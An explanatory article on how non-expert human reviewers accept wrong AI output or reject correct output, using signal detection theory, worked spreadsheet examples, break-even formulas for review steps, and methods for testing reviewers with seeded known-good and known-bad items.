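# Can non-experts verify AI-produced work? How reviewers accept wrong work and reject correct work as models improve

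## The two errors a reviewer of AI work can make

In human review of AI work, a person looks at something an AI system has produced, such as a report, a computer program or a diagnosis, and accepts, rejects or edits it before anyone uses it. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for human oversight in high-risk uses of AI, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that such oversight depends on people detecting errors reliably. But the reviewer often could not have done the work and has no obvious way to tell whether it is good.

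Suppose an office uses an AI to write 100 spreadsheet analyses, one for each of a firm's shops, to work out whether the shop covers its costs. A manager checks every analysis before it goes out. The manager knows the business and can read a spreadsheet, but could not have built the analyses. Sixty of the analyses are correct and 40 are wrong, but nobody in the office knows which.

The manager can let a wrong analysis through, which is a false acceptance, or turn down a correct one, which is a false rejection. Suppose the results look like this:

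| | Manager accepts | Manager rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis is correct | 48 | 12 (false rejections) | 60 |
| Analysis is wrong | 20 (false acceptances) | 20 (errors caught) | 40 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Two rates describe this manager. The catch rate is the share of wrong pieces that the reviewer rejects, here 20 out of 40, or 50%. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct pieces that the reviewer rejects, here 12 out of 60, or 20%. It is easy to divide by the wrong total. Of the 32 analyses the manager rejected, 12 were correct, which is more than a third, but the false-rejection rate is still 20% because it compares those 12 with all the correct work. (How much good the review does the office also depends on what replaces the 32 rejected analyses.)

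Neither rate means much alone. A manager who tossed a coin over each analysis would, on average, also catch 20 of the 40 wrong ones, but would reject 30 correct ones too. The psychologist David Heeger makes the same point with an example about lawsuits in his lecture notes, *Signal Detection Theory*. A commission in Boston looked at 10,000 medical cases and found 100 that doctors had handled very badly, and patients had sued in only 20 of those. Some commentators concluded that people do not sue doctors enough, but supporting that conclusion requires knowing how many of the other 9,900 cases also led to a lawsuit. Similarly, an office that counts only the AI errors its reviewers catch doesn't know how much correct work they reject. It also gives them a reason to reject too much. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who design tests of how well people work with AI, point out in *Measuring the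 Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test which scores only the errors found rewards suspicion.

### Seeing the difference and drawing the line

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions under uncertainty, separates two meanings of "careful". A careful reviewer may be good at telling correct work from wrong work, or may require strong evidence before accepting any work. Heeger explains the theory with a radiologist looking for a tumour in a scan, and it applies equally well to the manager.

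Each analysis leaves the manager with some doubt, perhaps because a total looks too high or a formula seems to point at the wrong column. Wrong analyses raise more doubt on average than correct ones, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look clean. Plotting how often each level of doubt occurs therefore gives two overlapping humps, one for correct work and one for wrong work. The reviewer's discrimination is the distance between the humps relative to their spread. More knowledge or better evidence moves the humps farther apart.

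The manager rejects work when their doubt about it reaches a threshold, and sends out the rest. As long as some correct work raises at least as much doubt as some wrong work, no threshold gets every decision right. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong work but also rejects more correct work, and raising it does the reverse.

Researchers call discrimination "sensitivity" or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and they call the threshold the "criterion" or, in Langer and colleagues' paper, "response bias". A caught error is a "hit" and a false rejection is a "false alarm". The term "correct rejection" can mislead newcomers, because it means a correct piece of work that the reviewer *accepts*. The reviewer has rejected the suspicion that something is wrong with the work.

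Now suppose that after an embarrassing mistake, the manager starts sending work back on slighter doubts. The catch rate rises from 50% to 80%, and the false-rejection rate rises from 20% to 50%. The manager now catches 32 of the 40 wrong analyses, up from 20, but also rejects 30 of the 60 correct ones, up from 12. Correct decisions therefore fall from 68 in 100 to 62, which someone counting only caught errors would miss. The gap between the two rates, a rough measure of discrimination, is still 30 percentage points, so the manager has become stricter without getting any better at telling good work from bad.

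Strictness can still be the better policy. If the AI were worse and 70 of the 100 analyses were wrong, the strict manager would make 71 right decisions and the lenient one 59. The best threshold also depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Heeger describes two equally trained doctors who look at the same scan but use different thresholds, because one worries most about missing an early tumour and the other about needless surgery. Peh and colleagues explain that the best threshold depends on both how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is, so a reviewer can be too lenient or too suspicious for the stakes.

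Experimental evidence suggests that thresholds can move separately from discrimination. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. Some people worked alone, while others saw recommendations that the researchers had prepared with the language model GPT-4 and that were right 70% of the time. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Neither accuracy nor discrimination differed significantly between the groups, so accuracy scores alone would not have revealed the shift. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge did not affect their thresholds. The experiment tested judgments about themes in word puzzles, not about AI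 errors, and with 20 puzzles per person it could have missed a small change in discrimination.

The distinction also helps explain what went wrong in a review. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper about language models that review other systems' recommendations, describes two ways a long display of careful working could mislead a reviewer. The display could make errors harder to see, which is a loss of discrimination, or it could invite more doubt, so that the reviewer rejects more correct work while still seeing errors as well as before. A reviewer with the first problem needs better evidence, while one with the second needs a different threshold.

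### What makes someone a non-expert

A non-expert is a reviewer who could not reliably have done the work correctly themselves. Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the task. A senior accountant is an expert on the firm's tax return but a non-expert on the program that schedules the firm's deliveries.

The term "non-expert" here comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used an experimental design called sandwiching, in which the AI's ability on a task lies between that of ordinary participants and that of specialists. The participants understand the task but lack some skill or knowledge it requires. The term was hard to apply even in a small group. The researchers assigned five people to each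 of two tasks, and in each, one person working without the AI far outscored the other four: 84% against 57% on specialised exam questions, and 89% against 49% on questions about a long story. These two people also beat the AI, so the researchers left them out of the results.

Any fluent, college-educated reader can answer the story questions after reading the text, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. The participants had only five minutes, so lack of time made them non-experts, and many reviewers at work are in the same position. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which studies people ordering software from an AI in plain language, describes the user's weakness as situational, because users may lack the time and attention to check a large output as well as the knowledge.

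Bowman and colleagues' definition also requires that non-experts be unable to oversee the AI reliably without help. For judging a review step, it is better to leave that open. A manager who could not build a cost analysis may well notice that it omits the rent. Whether people can judge work they could not have made has to be tested, and the answer may differ from task to task. A weak reviewer is one whose catch rate is little or no higher than their false-rejection rate, and may be a non-expert or a tired specialist.

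### Two different gaps in quality

When people say that AI is "pulling ahead", they may mean ahead of its reviewer or ahead of older models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured both gaps on short consulting, management and data-analysis tasks, which expert graders marked out of 7. People working without AI averaged 3.52, while the best model working alone averaged above 6.0. Among the models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training went with a grade about half a point higher.

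The gap between an AI and its reviewer can change independently of the gap between the old and new models. Suppose the office replaces its AI with a newer one that gets 80 analyses right instead of 60, and the manager, working alone, would get 40 right. The gap between the models is 20 points, and the gap between the AI and the manager has grown from 20 points to 40. If a colleague who would get 80 right alone takes over the reviewing, the gap between AI and reviewer disappears, but the gap between the models is still 20 points. The gap between AI and reviewer matters for choosing who should review, while the gap between models affects whether last year's figures for a reviewer still hold, because the manager's 50% catch rate applied to the old model's mistakes and the new model may make different ones.

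### Three kinds of study

Experiments on people and AI come in three kinds, and writers often cite them together as if they measured the same thing.

In some studies, people judge AI work as a manager would. If the researchers know which pieces are wrong, they can calculate how often people accept wrong work and how often they reject correct work. *EduPanel* (2026) comes close to this design. Twelve experts scored teaching videos on ten qualities, first without the AI and later with its score and reasons in view. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were off by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors. The experts also saw unaltered AI scores, so the design can reveal needless suspicion as well as missed errors.

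In other studies, people edit AI work or produce something with an AI's help, and a grader marks the result. Merali's experiment also had a part like this, in which professionals did their tasks with help from one of 13 models. The participants didn't accept or reject work, so there is no catch rate. A final grade of 4 could come from someone who improved a poor draft or someone who made a good one worse, and an editor can do both in different parts of the same document.

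In the third kind, people answer the same questions as the AI without seeing its answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected such answers on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the AI. Such comparisons show who knows more and whether people and AI make different mistakes, but they don't show how well the people would review the AI.

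How often people answer correctly on their own can be a poor guide to how often they will catch an AI's mistakes. On the questions that the AI got wrong, Shi and colleagues' committees were right 36.7% of the time without help. When people first saw up to three candidate answers from the same model, their accuracy on those questions was only 20.6%. With a second form of help, from a different model, the figure was 21.8%, down from 36.2%. On questions that the AI got right, people did better with help than without it. Shi and colleagues present these as observed differences between conditions, not as proven effects of the help, and choosing a final answer is not quite the same as accepting or rejecting one. Unaided accuracy can also underestimate how many mistakes reviewers catch, because a reviewer can often see that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

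In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice was incorrect, they resisted it 92% of the time if they thought no cited source supported it, and 35% of the time if they thought at least one did. Their unaided scores could not have predicted this difference, because they saw no citations when working alone.

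Results from editing and joint work do not carry over to accept-or-reject decisions. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. The experiments used models that are now old, and compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse on decisions and better on creating content.

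Studies of people judging AI answers can also differ from a real review step in how often the judges expect the AI to be wrong. Recchia and colleagues note that in some earlier experiments, researchers had the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time. Their own participants knew that the AI was right most of the time, as most reviewers at work do. A person who expects half the answers to be wrong has more reason to reject one over a slight doubt than a person who expects a quarter to be wrong, so the same reviewer could have quite different catch and false-rejection rates in the two kinds of experiment.

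## Working out whether a review step improves the work

A review step changes only the pieces the reviewer rejects, so its effect depends on which pieces those are and what replaces them. Suppose the manager sends every rejected analysis to an assistant, who builds a new one by hand without looking at the AI's version and gets it right 60% of the time.

When the AI gets 60 analyses out of 100 right, the manager rejects 20 wrong ones and 12 correct ones, and the AI redoes them. On average, 12 of the 20 wrong analyses come back correct, and 4.8 of the 12 correct ones come back wrong. The office ends up with 67.2 correct analyses instead of 60.

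### The formula and its break-even point

The same sum works for any reviewer. Besides the catch rate (c) and the false-rejection rate (f), it needs two more numbers:

- AI accuracy (a), the share of the AI's pieces that are correct before review
- redo accuracy (h), the share of pieces that come out correct when a person does or redoes them

The reviewer accepts a(1 − f) of correct work. The rejected pile holds af of correct work and (1 − a)c of wrong work, and a share h of that pile comes out right after the redo. Adding the two sources of correct work gives:

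accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + [af + (1 − a)c]h

Without a review, accuracy would have been a. Subtracting a leaves the effect of the review:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)ch − af(1 − h)

The term (1 − a)ch is the repaired work, where the AI got a piece wrong, the reviewer caught it, and the new version is right. The term af(1 − h) is the spoiled work, where the AI got a piece right, the reviewer rejected it, and the new version is wrong. Wrong work that the reviewer accepts appears in neither term because it would have gone out anyway, so a false acceptance misses a chance to improve the work but, unlike a false rejection, can't make it worse.

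The table keeps the manager's catch rate at 50%, the false-rejection rate at 20% and the assistant's accuracy at 60%, and changes only the AI.

| AI accuracy | Repaired, per 100 | Spoiled, per 100 | Accuracy after review | Change in points | Share of rejections that fall on correct work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.0 | 4.8 | 67.2% | +7.2 | 38% |
| 79% | 6.3 | 6.3 | 79.0% | 0 | 60% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 7.2 | 85.8% | −4.2 | 78% |
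| 98% | 0.6 | 7.8 | 90.8% | −7.2 | 95% |

The manager is equally good at the job in every row. A better AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct work to reject by mistake, and that alone can make a useful review harmful. Review raises accuracy only when the share of rejected pieces that were already correct (last column) is lower than the accuracy of redone work, which is 60% here.

Setting the change to zero gives the AI accuracy at which the review breaks even:

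break-even AI accuracy = ch ÷ [ch + f(1 − h)]

The manager's break-even point is 0.30 ÷ 0.38, or about 79%. The result depends heavily on who redoes the rejected analyses. If the manager redid them and got 40% right, the break-even point would fall to 62.5%, and the gain with the original AI would shrink from 7.2 points to 0.8. If a colleague who gets 80% right redid them, the break-even point would rise to 91%.

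The catch rate and the false-rejection rate affect the break-even point only through their ratio. Doubling the manager's catch rate to 100% would raise the break-even point to 88%, and so would halving the false-rejection rate to 10%. An office that wants its review to stay useful as the AI improves can therefore gain as much from reducing false rejections as from catching more errors.

Strictness also matters more as the AI improves. The stricter manager from the earlier example, who catches 80% of wrong work and rejects 50% of correct work, adds 7.2 points when the AI is 60% accurate, the same as the lenient manager. When the AI is 90% accurate, the lenient manager subtracts 4.2 points and the strict one subtracts 13.2. An office that became stricter while its AI was poor would have seen no harm at the time.

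A small experiment with AI models in both roles shows why a high catch rate can mislead. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had one model answer 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. The same model or a different one then reviewed each answer, and the first model revised those the reviewer rejected. When the model reviewed its own answers, it caught 85% of the wrong ones but also rejected 35% of the correct ones. The revisions repaired nine answers and spoiled three, a net gain small enough to be due to chance. A reviewer from a different family of models caught 56% of the wrong answers and rejected 2% of the correct ones. The revisions after its review repaired twelve answers and spoiled none.

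Self-review rejected 18 correct answers, but only three became wrong, because in the other 15 cases the model gave the same answer again despite the criticism. If all 18 had become wrong, accuracy would have dropped to 43%. The formula uses a single redo accuracy, h, but here it was 83% for answers that had been right and 22% for answers that had been wrong. People who redo work may show a similar split, since the work that AI gets wrong is often hard for them too. An office that has both figures can use a separate h in each term.

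### Equal rates and equal counts

The complaint that a reviewer "rejects correct work as often as wrong work" could be about rates or counts, and each calls for a different response.

If the rates are equal, the reviewer rejects the same share of correct work as of wrong work, and their judgment adds nothing to accuracy. The rejected work is then a random sample of the AI's output, so redoing it helps only if h is higher than a. In that case, redoing everything would help more. If h is lower than a, accepting everything would give more accurate results than redoing the rejected work.

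Even a competent reviewer can reject as many correct pieces as wrong ones once errors become scarce. When the AI is about 71% accurate, the manager rejects 14 correct and 14 wrong analyses in every 100. The review still raises accuracy by nearly 3 percentage points, because the assistant repairs 60% of the rejected analyses that were wrong and spoils only 40% of those that were correct. At 90% accuracy, the manager rejects 18 correct analyses for every 5 wrong ones, but still rejects wrong work at two and a half times the rate of correct work. A log full of mistaken rejections is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer can't tell good work from bad, though it is good evidence that the review is doing harm.

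People can have some ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice and still reject more correct advice than wrong. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets in which people made yes-or-no judgments with an AI's advice, such as whether a video was fake or a skin lesion cancerous. When people disagreed with the AI, they rejected 80% of its wrong advice and 66% of its correct advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But the AI was right more often than wrong in these disagreements, so out of every 100 cases, people rejected about 14 correct pieces of advice and 10 wrong ones.

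Berger and colleagues assume that people never abandon an answer that the AI shares. On that assumption, these figures imply an overall catch rate of about 45% and a false-rejection rate of about 18%, close to the invented manager's. The AI was right 77% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so each rejection of wrong advice gained a right answer and each rejection of correct advice lost one. On these averages, people's rejections therefore lost three or four more right answers per 100 than they gained.

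### When errors cost more than rejections

Accuracy gives every wrong piece the same weight and doesn't measure the consequences of a rejection. Often nobody redoes rejected work straight away. A bank that doubts a payment may hold it, so a false rejection delays the payment but doesn't create a new error. Review can then be worthwhile even though fewer correct pieces get through.

With an AI that is 98% accurate, the manager catches one error in every 100 analyses and wrongly rejects 19.6 correct ones. Before counting the cost of checking, the review is worthwhile only if an accepted error costs more than 19.6 times as much as a false rejection. This threshold is the number of false rejections per error caught, af ÷ [(1 − a)c], and it falls to 3.6 when the AI is 90% accurate and 0.6 when it is 60% accurate. If each false rejection costs £50 and each check costs £5, reviewing 100 analyses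 costs £980 in false rejections and £500 in checking, so catching the one error must save at least £1,480.

When someone redoes the rejected work, the harm errors cause is not enough to justify the review, because the new versions contain errors too. When the AI is 98% accurate, 9.2 in 100 analyses are wrong after the manager's review and the assistant's rework, compared with 2 if the office had accepted everything. The review removes one of the AI's errors and adds 8.2 of the assistant's. If all errors are equally harmful, the review looks worse the more harmful they are. It is worthwhile only if the AI's error is more than about eight times as harmful as each of the assistant's.

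Errors in some kinds of work differ greatly in severity. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, experts compared GPT-5's work with a human professional's. Other experts then rated the cases GPT-5 had lost, and judged about 3% catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about 29% either catastrophic or unfit for use. Most often, they judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. A reviewer who reliably stops catastrophic failures may be worth keeping despite a poor overall catch rate, which is a reason to measure catch rates separately for serious errors.

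*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI systems that read figures from financial documents, makes a similar argument about average scores. Many correct but unimportant fields can hide one wrong payment amount, so it sets separate limits for critical errors. It also gives a rule for deciding when to review:

AI accuracy < 1 − (error rate after review) − (cost of review ÷ loss from an error)

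In the manager's case with the 60% accurate AI, review lowers the error rate from 40% to 32.8%, a drop of 7.2 points. Under the rule, the review is worth doing if it costs less than 7.2% of the loss from an error. If a wrong analysis costs the firm £1,000, the checking and redoing together must cost less than £72 per analysis. With the 98% accurate AI, review raises the error rate, so it wouldn't be worth doing even if it were free.

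Factories had to decide whether to inspect their output long before AI. The quality expert W. Edwards Deming criticised inspecting samples and in 1986 proposed a tipping point between inspecting nothing and inspecting everything, starting from the cost of inspecting one unit (Baudin, 2017).

### Reviewing the AI's work or doing it by hand

An office may also want to know whether using the AI and reviewing its work takes less time than doing the work by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled an expert who tries the AI once, reviews the result and starts again by hand if it isn't good enough:

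expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task by hand

The AI's win rate, w, is the share of tasks on which graders preferred its work to a professional's. A task took an expert 404 minutes on average, and a review took 109 minutes. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so after reviewing its work the expert would usually have to do the task anyway, and would take longer than without the AI. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, which made trying it first 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. On these figures, trying the AI first saves time only if it wins more than about 28% of the time.

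The time spent reviewing limits how much time AI can save, however good it becomes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that an expert who reviews every piece of GPT-5's work could be at most 3.56 times as fast, even if every piece were perfect or needed no time to fix. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI in regulated firms, full review is worthwhile where checking takes much less effort than producing the work, as when an AI copies details out of documents, but not where checking takes nearly as much effort as making the judgment. *Queue & AI* (2026) notes an easily overlooked delay, since other tasks wait while the reviewer checks a draft.

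The time saved must also exceed the time lost to any extra errors. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the increase in errors per task, which gives the number of minutes an error can take up before the AI stops being worthwhile. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants did a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who used GPT-4 after an overview of how to prompt it finished 11.5 minutes faster than those who worked without it, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

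These models of time and cost mostly ignore the chance that a review spoils good work. GDPval's calculation assumes that the expert's own version is always good, and Lijo notes that it also assumes perfect review. Lijo's own model assumes that every repaired draft is sound. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates checks on US food-benefit payments, and in its simulation a false alarm takes five minutes of the reviewer's time and does no other harm. Under such assumptions a review can waste time but never lower accuracy, so these models cannot show the harm in the lower rows of the table.

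### Rates that do not stay fixed

The table also assumes that the catch rate and the false-rejection rate stay the same as the AI changes. A new model's errors may be harder to spot, and reviewers may pay less attention when errors are rare. Even a rational reviewer would spend less time checking a better AI's work. Lijo works through an example in which finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and letting it through wastes 10 hours. If 40% of drafts are wrong, the best policy is to check each one for about 19 minutes, which catches 98% of the errors. If 2% are wrong, the best checking time drops to about 4 minutes, which catches 58%. Below an error rate of about 0.85%, checking isn't worth the time. Until the AI's error rate falls that low, the share of drafts that go out wrong stays at about 0.85%, so improvements in the AI make the work faster but no more accurate.

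Lijo then told AI reviewers the true error rate of the drafts they were checking and the cost of each check. When the error rate was 2%, the reviewers checked nothing in three out of four reviews. When it was 10% or higher, they checked every line in every review. A catch rate measured on a poor model's drafts could therefore be far too high for a good model's drafts.

An AI that is accurate on average may also still need review on some kinds of cases. An AI that is 90% accurate overall might get 98% of ordinary shops right and 60% of shops with unusual leases. With the manager's rates, reviewing every analysis would lower accuracy, while reviewing only the unusual shops would raise it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this kind of split in an online fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o. Where the AI was confident, people who saw its assessment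 did worse than the AI alone. Where it rated a claim as equally likely to be true or false, they were right 62% of the time. Leaving the confident cases to the AI and giving people the rest produced 74.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% when people decided every case with its help. In an August 2026 update, the researchers estimated that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even the best division of labour would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

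Comparing accuracy before and after review shows whether a review step helped, but not how well the reviewer judged the work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) applies a formula like the one above, but without false rejections, to a clinician who diagnosed 38 patients. The AI alone was fully right on 36.8% of cases and the clinician with the AI on 39.5%, a difference of one patient. The clinician working alone was right on 44.7%, but took longer. Huang and colleagues infer from these figures that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. If the clinician also rejected 20% of the AI's correct diagnoses, the same results would imply a catch rate of about 24%.

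## Testing how well a reviewer tells good work from bad

To work out the effect of a review, an office needs to know the reviewer's catch rate and false-rejection rate. It can't measure either on ordinary work, because nobody in the office knows which analyses are wrong. It can measure both by mixing seeded items, which are pieces already known to be right or wrong, into the real work without marking them.

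Airports have tested security officers in a similar way for years. X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs into the pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the officer reacts. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these projections, seen by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. Officers who caught more of the projected items were more likely to catch the real ones. They found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected ones, so the projected items seem to have been easier to spot.

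### Setting up the test

The office starts by collecting analyses already known to be right or wrong, say 20 of each. The best source is the AI's own past work, because the manager will meet the same kinds of mistake again. If that work contains too few mistakes, someone can plant errors in correct analyses. Peh and colleagues do this in the SIAA Standard, a test in which candidates do real tasks with a live AI. They first told the AI to state a falsehood, but it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which revealed the attempt to plant an error. Now a program inserts the error after the AI has replied. The errors imitate common faults in machine-written summaries, such as claims that the source doesn't support.

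Some of the correct pieces in the test should look wrong, such as an analysis of a shop whose rent really did double. If every odd-looking piece is wrong, a manager who rejects whatever looks odd will get a perfect score, and the test won't reveal that this habit leads the manager to reject correct work every week.

The seeded pieces then go into the ordinary queue, with the usual format and deadlines. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poor interfaces and too little viewing time among the things that stop people noticing signs of trouble, so a test under easier conditions than the real job may overstate the reviewer's ability. The share of wrong pieces also matters, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. At the airport, the machines added a threat to 2.9% of bags. The officers knew that the airport was monitoring them, but not which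 bags it had chosen. An office also needs a way to pull back any seeded wrong piece that the manager accepts before a customer relies on it.

For each seeded piece, the office records whether the manager sent it out, changed it or returned it. A remark that a total "looks a bit high" doesn't count as a catch if the manager sent the analysis out anyway. The office can calculate both rates from these records.

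If a test doesn't measure how often reviewers reject correct work, a reviewer can get full marks by rejecting everything. The airport's records have this weakness despite their size. The system counted the bags that officers stopped, but officers stopped many of them for oversized bottles or laptops left inside, so Buser and colleagues could not tell how often officers saw a threat that wasn't there. An officer who stops more bags on slight suspicion will tend to score better, and European rules prescribe extra training for officers who score below a set level.

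Scoring the finished work has the opposite fault. With an AI that is 98% accurate, a manager who never opens the analyses will send out work that is 98% correct. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the best effortless strategy an item's "AI floor". If the floor is g, and F is the chance that a person can do the human part of the task, the chance of passing is:

g + (1 − g)F

When guessing alone scores 50%, a test needs three times as many items to measure people of middling ability as precisely as it would if guessing scored nothing. Measuring the share of errors a reviewer catches avoids this problem, because someone who accepts everything catches none. But a reviewer could hand the checking to another AI. When Peh and colleagues gave a current model a draft containing errors, along with its source, the model corrected every error in all 15 runs. If the office allows such help at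 work, the test should allow it too, and the score then measures the reviewer and the AI together. The evidence for the SIAA Standard so far comes from simulations, and the researchers work for the institute developing the standard as a commercial product.

### Calculating discrimination and the threshold

The gap between the two rates is a rough measure of discrimination. Signal detection theory has a better one, d′, which measures the distance between the two humps of doubt:

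d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and most spreadsheets include it. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer rejects correct and wrong work at the same rate. The same two numbers give the threshold:

threshold = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

A reviewer with a positive threshold needs a lot of doubt before rejecting, and one with a negative threshold rejects readily.

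Rates of 0% and 100% are common in short tests, and z is infinite for both. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of pieces, so 20 rejections out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. The office should apply it to every reviewer, including those whose rates are not 0% or 100%.

Suppose two reviewers each judge 20 wrong pieces and 20 correct ones:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
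|---|---|---|
| Wrong pieces rejected | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct pieces rejected | 4 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 28 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Catch rate after correction | 59.5% | 78.6% |
| False-rejection rate after correction | 21.4% | 73.8% |
| d′ | 1.03 | 0.15 |
| Threshold | 0.28 | −0.71 |

For A, z is 0.24 for the catch rate and −0.79 for the false-rejection rate, a difference of 1.03. B caught four more errors than A but rejected 31 of the 40 pieces, and was almost as likely to reject a correct piece as a wrong one. An office that counted only caught errors would still prefer B.

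The correction makes scores depend slightly on the length of the test. A perfect reviewer gets a d′ of 3.96 on 20 wrong and 20 correct pieces, but only 2.77 on five of each, so comparisons are safest between people who took tests of the same length.

A good threshold in the test may be a bad one at work, because half the test pieces are wrong. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold:

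β = (share of correct work ÷ share of wrong work) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a false acceptance)

The reviewer should reject a piece when the signs of trouble in it are at least β times as likely in wrong work as in correct work. If the signs of trouble follow bell curves of equal width for wrong and correct work, the matching threshold is the natural logarithm of β divided by d′. When the AI is 90% accurate and missing an error is as bad as a false rejection, β is 9, and reviewer A's threshold should rise from 0.28 to 2.13. A would then reject only about 5% of wrong pieces and 0.4% of correct ones. If missing an error is instead nine times as bad as a false rejection, β is 1 and the best threshold is 0, so A would reject about 70% of wrong pieces and 30% of correct ones.

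### How many seeded pieces a test needs

Twenty pieces of each kind are too few for most purposes. Reviewer A caught 12 out of 20, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81% for A's true catch rate. The interval for A's false rejection rate, based on 4 out of 20, is 6% to 44%. A's d′ could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.9, and B's from about −0.7 to 1.0. These ranges overlap, so the test hasn't established that A is better than B. If each reviewer kept the same rates on 100 pieces of each kind, the interval for A's catch rate would narrow to 50% to 70%, and the difference between the reviewers would be unlikely to be due to chance.

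A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a reviewer accepts all 20 correct pieces, the true false-rejection rate could still be as high as 14%. The number of correct pieces that a reviewer must accept, without a single rejection, to show at 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit L is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − L)

That means 29 pieces for a limit of 10%, and 59 for a limit of 5%.

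Ranking reviewers against one another takes even more test items. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. About 100 projected threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals call for at least 0.8 and preferably 0.9, which took an average of 214 and 481 projected threats respectively. As officers improved to catching about nine threats in ten, their scores bunched together, and by the last half-year a reliability of 0.7 required 189 projected threats. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images before scores bunch together.

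Reliability follows a simple rule as a test grows or shrinks. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has reliability:

kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

If testing each reviewer on 100 wrong pieces of work gave scores with a reliability of 0.7, as it did at the airport, testing on 20 would give about 0.32. Roughly two-thirds of the differences between reviewers' scores would be due to luck. At the airport's seeding rate, 100 wrong pieces would be spread over about 3,400 pieces of work, and a manager who checks 100 analyses a month would need nearly three years to check them all. A small office can instead pool its reviewers' results to judge the review step as a whole. Or it can hold a separate test with a higher share of wrong pieces, though people may behave differently in it.

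### Noticing an error and acting on it

*EduPanel* recorded both how far experts agreed with an AI's scores for teaching videos and whether they changed their own scores after seeing them. The experts first scored the videos themselves, then saw the AI's scores, each on a scale from 1 to 5. For each AI score, they rated their agreement from 1 to 5 and could then revise their own score. The researchers had altered 34 of the AI's 120 scores, then dropped eight that made poor tests, for instance because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Of the remaining 26, nine were too generous and 17 too harsh.

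If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They raised false alarms on 10% of the AI scores that were within a point of the reference score. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.1, close to reviewer A's, and a threshold of about 0.7, which is more lenient than A's. The experts caught 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They also caught more of the scores that were too generous (51%) than of those that were too harsh (40%).

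The experts' revisions hardly reflected this. They changed their own score in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was correct. By the same formula, those rates give a d′ of 0.15, equal to reviewer B's.

That comparison is a little unfair to the experts. They already had their own scores from the first round, so someone who spotted a bad AI score could rightly leave their own alone. The low revision rate therefore doesn't prove that experts ignored what they had noticed. About a sixth of the revisions made in response to planted errors also moved towards the false score. Still, a log of the experts' changes would have shown almost none of their ability to tell good scores from bad. And if an office sends out the AI's version unless someone changes it, a reviewer who objects to an error but doesn't correct it still lets it through.

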